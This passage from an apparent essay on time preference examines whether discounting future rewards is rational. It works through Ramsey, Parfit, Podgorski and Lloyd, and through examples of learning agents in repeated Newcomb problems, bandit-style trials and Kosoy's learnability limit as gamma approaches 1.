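The damage can spread to earlier meetings. Suppose the agent faces ten meetings and counts them all equally. If the predictor only checks the previous choice, the agent one-boxes nine times, two-boxes at the end, and loses nothing. If the predictor instead foresees each choice, it leaves the large box empty at the tenth meeting because it expects the agent to two-box. Nothing the agent does at the ninth meeting can change this, so it has no reason to one-box there either. The same argument applies to every earlier meeting, so the agent ends up with 10,000 dollars instead of 10,000,000. Game Theory 101's *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes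 that the same reasoning leads to defection in a prisoner's dilemma of any finite length.

A lower discount rate does not help here, which supports Demski's view that the problem may lie elsewhere. Kosoy did not address this case separately, but the earlier question still applies. The agent needs some way to learn that the predictor can foresee its last choice, and it cannot learn this in time from a single final meeting.

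### The case for zero time preference

Demski's question about incorrect discount functions is part of an older dispute over whether it is a mistake to care less about something merely because it comes later. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, thought it was, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributing it to "weakness of the imagination". He asked how much of its income a nation should save if it lasts forever and gives every date equal weight. To avoid comparing infinite totals, he added up the amounts by which enjoyment falls short of the highest level obtainable, which he called Bliss. This total can be finite if the nation reaches Bliss or approaches it quickly enough. The total is similar to undiscounted regret, with Bliss as the benchmark.

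Ramsey's rule is that the amount saved, multiplied by the benefit of spending one more pound, should equal the gap between Bliss and present enjoyment. In his illustration, a family with an income of 500 pounds should save about 300. The 200 pounds it spends give it 3 units of enjoyment out of a possible 8, and spending another pound would add about 1/60 of a unit. Multiplying 300 by 1/60 gives 5 units, which equals the gap. Ramsey admitted that this rate of saving was far higher than anyone would normally suggest.

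He also worked out the consequences of a constant discount rate, such as one that halves the weight of enjoyment every hundred years. He said the rate had to be constant for successive generations to have the same system of preferences. If people discounted the first fifty years more steeply, those alive in 1928 would compare enjoyment in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but those alive in 2000 would use the higher one. Strotz analysed this preference reversal 27 years later.

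Parfit (1981) made a more detailed case against discounting in public policy in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an effect next year counts about 16,000 times as much as the same effect in 200 years. Parfit argued that "a mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral". He thought the usual arguments for discounting relied on other facts that only roughly correlate with time, and that policymakers should consider those facts directly.

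For example, distant predictions are more often wrong, but they do not become less reliable by a fixed percentage each year. Money received early can earn interest, but people cannot reinvest their enjoyment of a beautiful landscape. If our descendants are richer than we are, an extra dollar will benefit them less, but some of them may be poorer. Parfit also considered the worry that equal weights would demand unlimited sacrifices from people alive now, and replied that we should then limit the sacrifice. If preventing a small disaster soon costs the same as preventing a large one later, a discount rate might favor preventing the small one, but this worry gives no reason to do so.

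Parfit was writing about policies that affect different people, so his argument doesn't show that one agent must weight every part of its own life equally. Still, his method applies to an agent that declines to learn. The earlier agent with γ = 0.9 takes a safe option that pays 0.5 and refuses to try one with a 1 in 20 chance of always paying 1. If this agent will certainly live for 1,000 steps and discounts later rewards only because they are later, Ramsey's view implies that its refusal is a mistake, since equal weights favour the trial in any life longer than 19 steps.

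But if the agent discounts because it has a 10% chance of dying at each step, refusing is right even if it values every moment of its life equally. Both agents refuse, so we cannot tell from the refusal alone whether an agent is biased. A similar worry about sacrifice arises here, because an agent can suffer heavy losses while it explores. A designer could limit those losses directly, rather than making the agent care less about everything it might learn.

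### The case for permitting a bias towards the near

Critics of near bias, the preference for having good things sooner, often say it rests on an arbitrary difference. Podgorski's *Rationality and Time Bias* (2024) examines this argument and finds that the argument depends on disputed views about preferences. David Hume held that reason neither requires nor forbids any basic desire, though we can criticise a desire that rests on a false belief. Others think some desires need justification but many do not. On either view, an agent may simply care more about tomorrow than about next year.

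A permissive view of this kind allows preferences that seem irrational. Podgorski imagines Garfield, who hates having pain on Mondays and for that reason alone would rather have a painful operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. If basic desires need no justification, Garfield is rational too. The formal theory of consistency also allows his preference. His weights depend on the date, as in an age-dependent discount function, so he never reverses his plans.

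Appealing to self-interest does not settle the matter either. Podgorski points out that rational people can care about things other than their own welfare. If we require only that they give their welfare some weight, they can also care about when things happen.

Jeff McMahan, Richard Pettigrew and, in later work, Parfit have defended favouring the near by arguing that we may care less about our future selves when fewer memories, beliefs and values connect us to them. Podgorski replies with the case of Jekyll, who must have a painful operation and take a pill that removes his memories and changes his personality for a day. The operation lasts one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. Their view gives Jekyll a reason to choose the longer operation, because he is only weakly connected to the person who would suffer it. Podgorski thinks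 he clearly should choose the shorter one.

Even if connectedness matters, it is unlikely to justify a constant γ. Arif Ahmed has shown that several connections fading at different rates do not combine into a constant discount rate. And if an agent's memories and goals never fade, connectedness gives it no reason to discount at all.

Arguments from consistency also don't settle what the discount rate should be. Callender doubts that rationality generally requires time consistency. Podgorski tries to make the argument against hyperbolic discounting depend less on what an agent does later. Podgorski's proposal is that anyone who discounts in a certain way is committed to endorsing the same way of discounting in the future, and that it is irrational to endorse a pattern that would let a trader exploit you. This counts against hyperbolic discounters but not against exponential ones, whether γ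 is 0.99 or 0.1.

*Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd, 2021) defends the stronger claim that nearness in time strengthens some moral duties. In Lloyd's example, someone in a bunker can stop only one of two missiles, one that will kill 5,000 people in five days and one that will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought the person should stop the first. Lloyd also cites a survey by Shane Frederick in which the median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives in 100 years to be as good as one saving 100 lives this year. This corresponds to a discount rate of about 1.2% a year, although Frederick warned that the form of the question may have suggested that people should discount.

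Lloyd acknowledges that nearly all philosophers who write about this reject discounting for time itself. Mogensen suggests in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that they may have overlooked reasons that depend on who is acting. For instance, people may owe more to their closer descendants than to remote ones.

Lloyd objects that exponential weights eventually make any number of future lives negligible. At 1% a year, one life now outweighs a billion lives about 2,060 years from now. Lloyd therefore prefers a curve that levels off above zero, and argues that we should accept the resulting time inconsistency.

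A curve like this can harm an agent that has to learn. Suppose an agent gives a reward d steps away the weight 0.01 + 0.99·0.9^d, and faces the same trial with a 1 in 20 chance of success. Because the weights never fall below 0.01, the possible gain over an endless future far exceeds the loss from a failed trial, so the agent wants to try the option at some point. But waiting one step reduces the weight on the likely loss by almost 10%, so it prefers to try later. At every step, the date it prefers for the trial is 43 steps away. If the agent does not foresee its own changes of mind, it postpones the trial forever. The exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 also never tries the option, but this is consistent with its preferences at every step.

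On the permissive view, then, an exponential discounter that declines to learn may be entirely rational, but it can still miss something it values. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.9 meets the predictor every 50 steps and gives the rule a 1% chance of being true. If the rule is true, one-boxing would bring the agent a reward worth about 5,150 dollars after discounting, at a cost of 1,000. The agent does not try it, because the chance seems too small. We could criticise the agent only for its belief, which may have been reasonable given its evidence.

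### The limit as a yardstick

We can read Kosoy's remark about having time to learn as a choice of which problems to study, rather than a claim that impatient agents have the wrong values. Computer scientists often judge a sorting algorithm by how its running time grows as lists get longer, without implying that short lists are a mistake. Similarly, the learnability criterion lets γ go to 1 to test whether an algorithm makes good use of a longer horizon. The agent that someone eventually builds can have any γ.

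The test is about a rule for choosing policies, so a rule that rejected the trial at every γ would fail, but rejecting it at one value is not evidence of failure. With the same beliefs, the Bayes-optimal rule rejects the 1 in 20 trial at γ = 0.9 and selects it at γ = 0.99.

Repeated Newcomb encounters separate good rules from bad ones in the same way. Suppose the encounters are 100 steps apart and we rescale the rewards so that $1,001,000 counts as 1. At γ = 0.9, two-boxing is the best policy. If an algorithm keeps two-boxing as γ goes to 1, its regret approaches about 0.01, because it loses almost a full unit of reward every 100 steps. If it learns to one-box once γ is high enough, its regret goes to zero.

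The interval has to stay fixed as γ rises. If it grew in proportion to the agent's horizon, say to 10/(1−γ) steps (about 14 effective horizons), then γ^n would stay near 0.00005 and two-boxing would be best for every γ. So the theory favours learning only when the agent's horizon grows faster than the delays in its environment.

Kosoy applies the same limit to games between learners. Kosoy was fairly confident that mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma as γ goes to 1, if each player can respond only to the other's previous move. "Stable" refers to a stricter kind of equilibrium that Kosoy had proposed earlier. A bolder conjecture, covering other games and players with limited memory, is that no stable outcome could be improved for one player without harming another.

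This test cannot settle Demski's last encounter, however. A single meeting at a fixed date has at most 1−γ of the total weight, so losing the million there adds at most 0.01 to an agent's regret at γ = 0.99 and 0.000001 at γ = 0.999999. As γ approaches 1, the loss shrinks to zero whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes, and so does the loss from all ten meetings in the earlier example. An algorithm can therefore pass the test and still do badly in any situation that it meets only a few times. The theory would cover such cases only if the agent met many similar problems, as with Kosoy's series of predictors, or practised on small ones beforehand, as Demski proposed.
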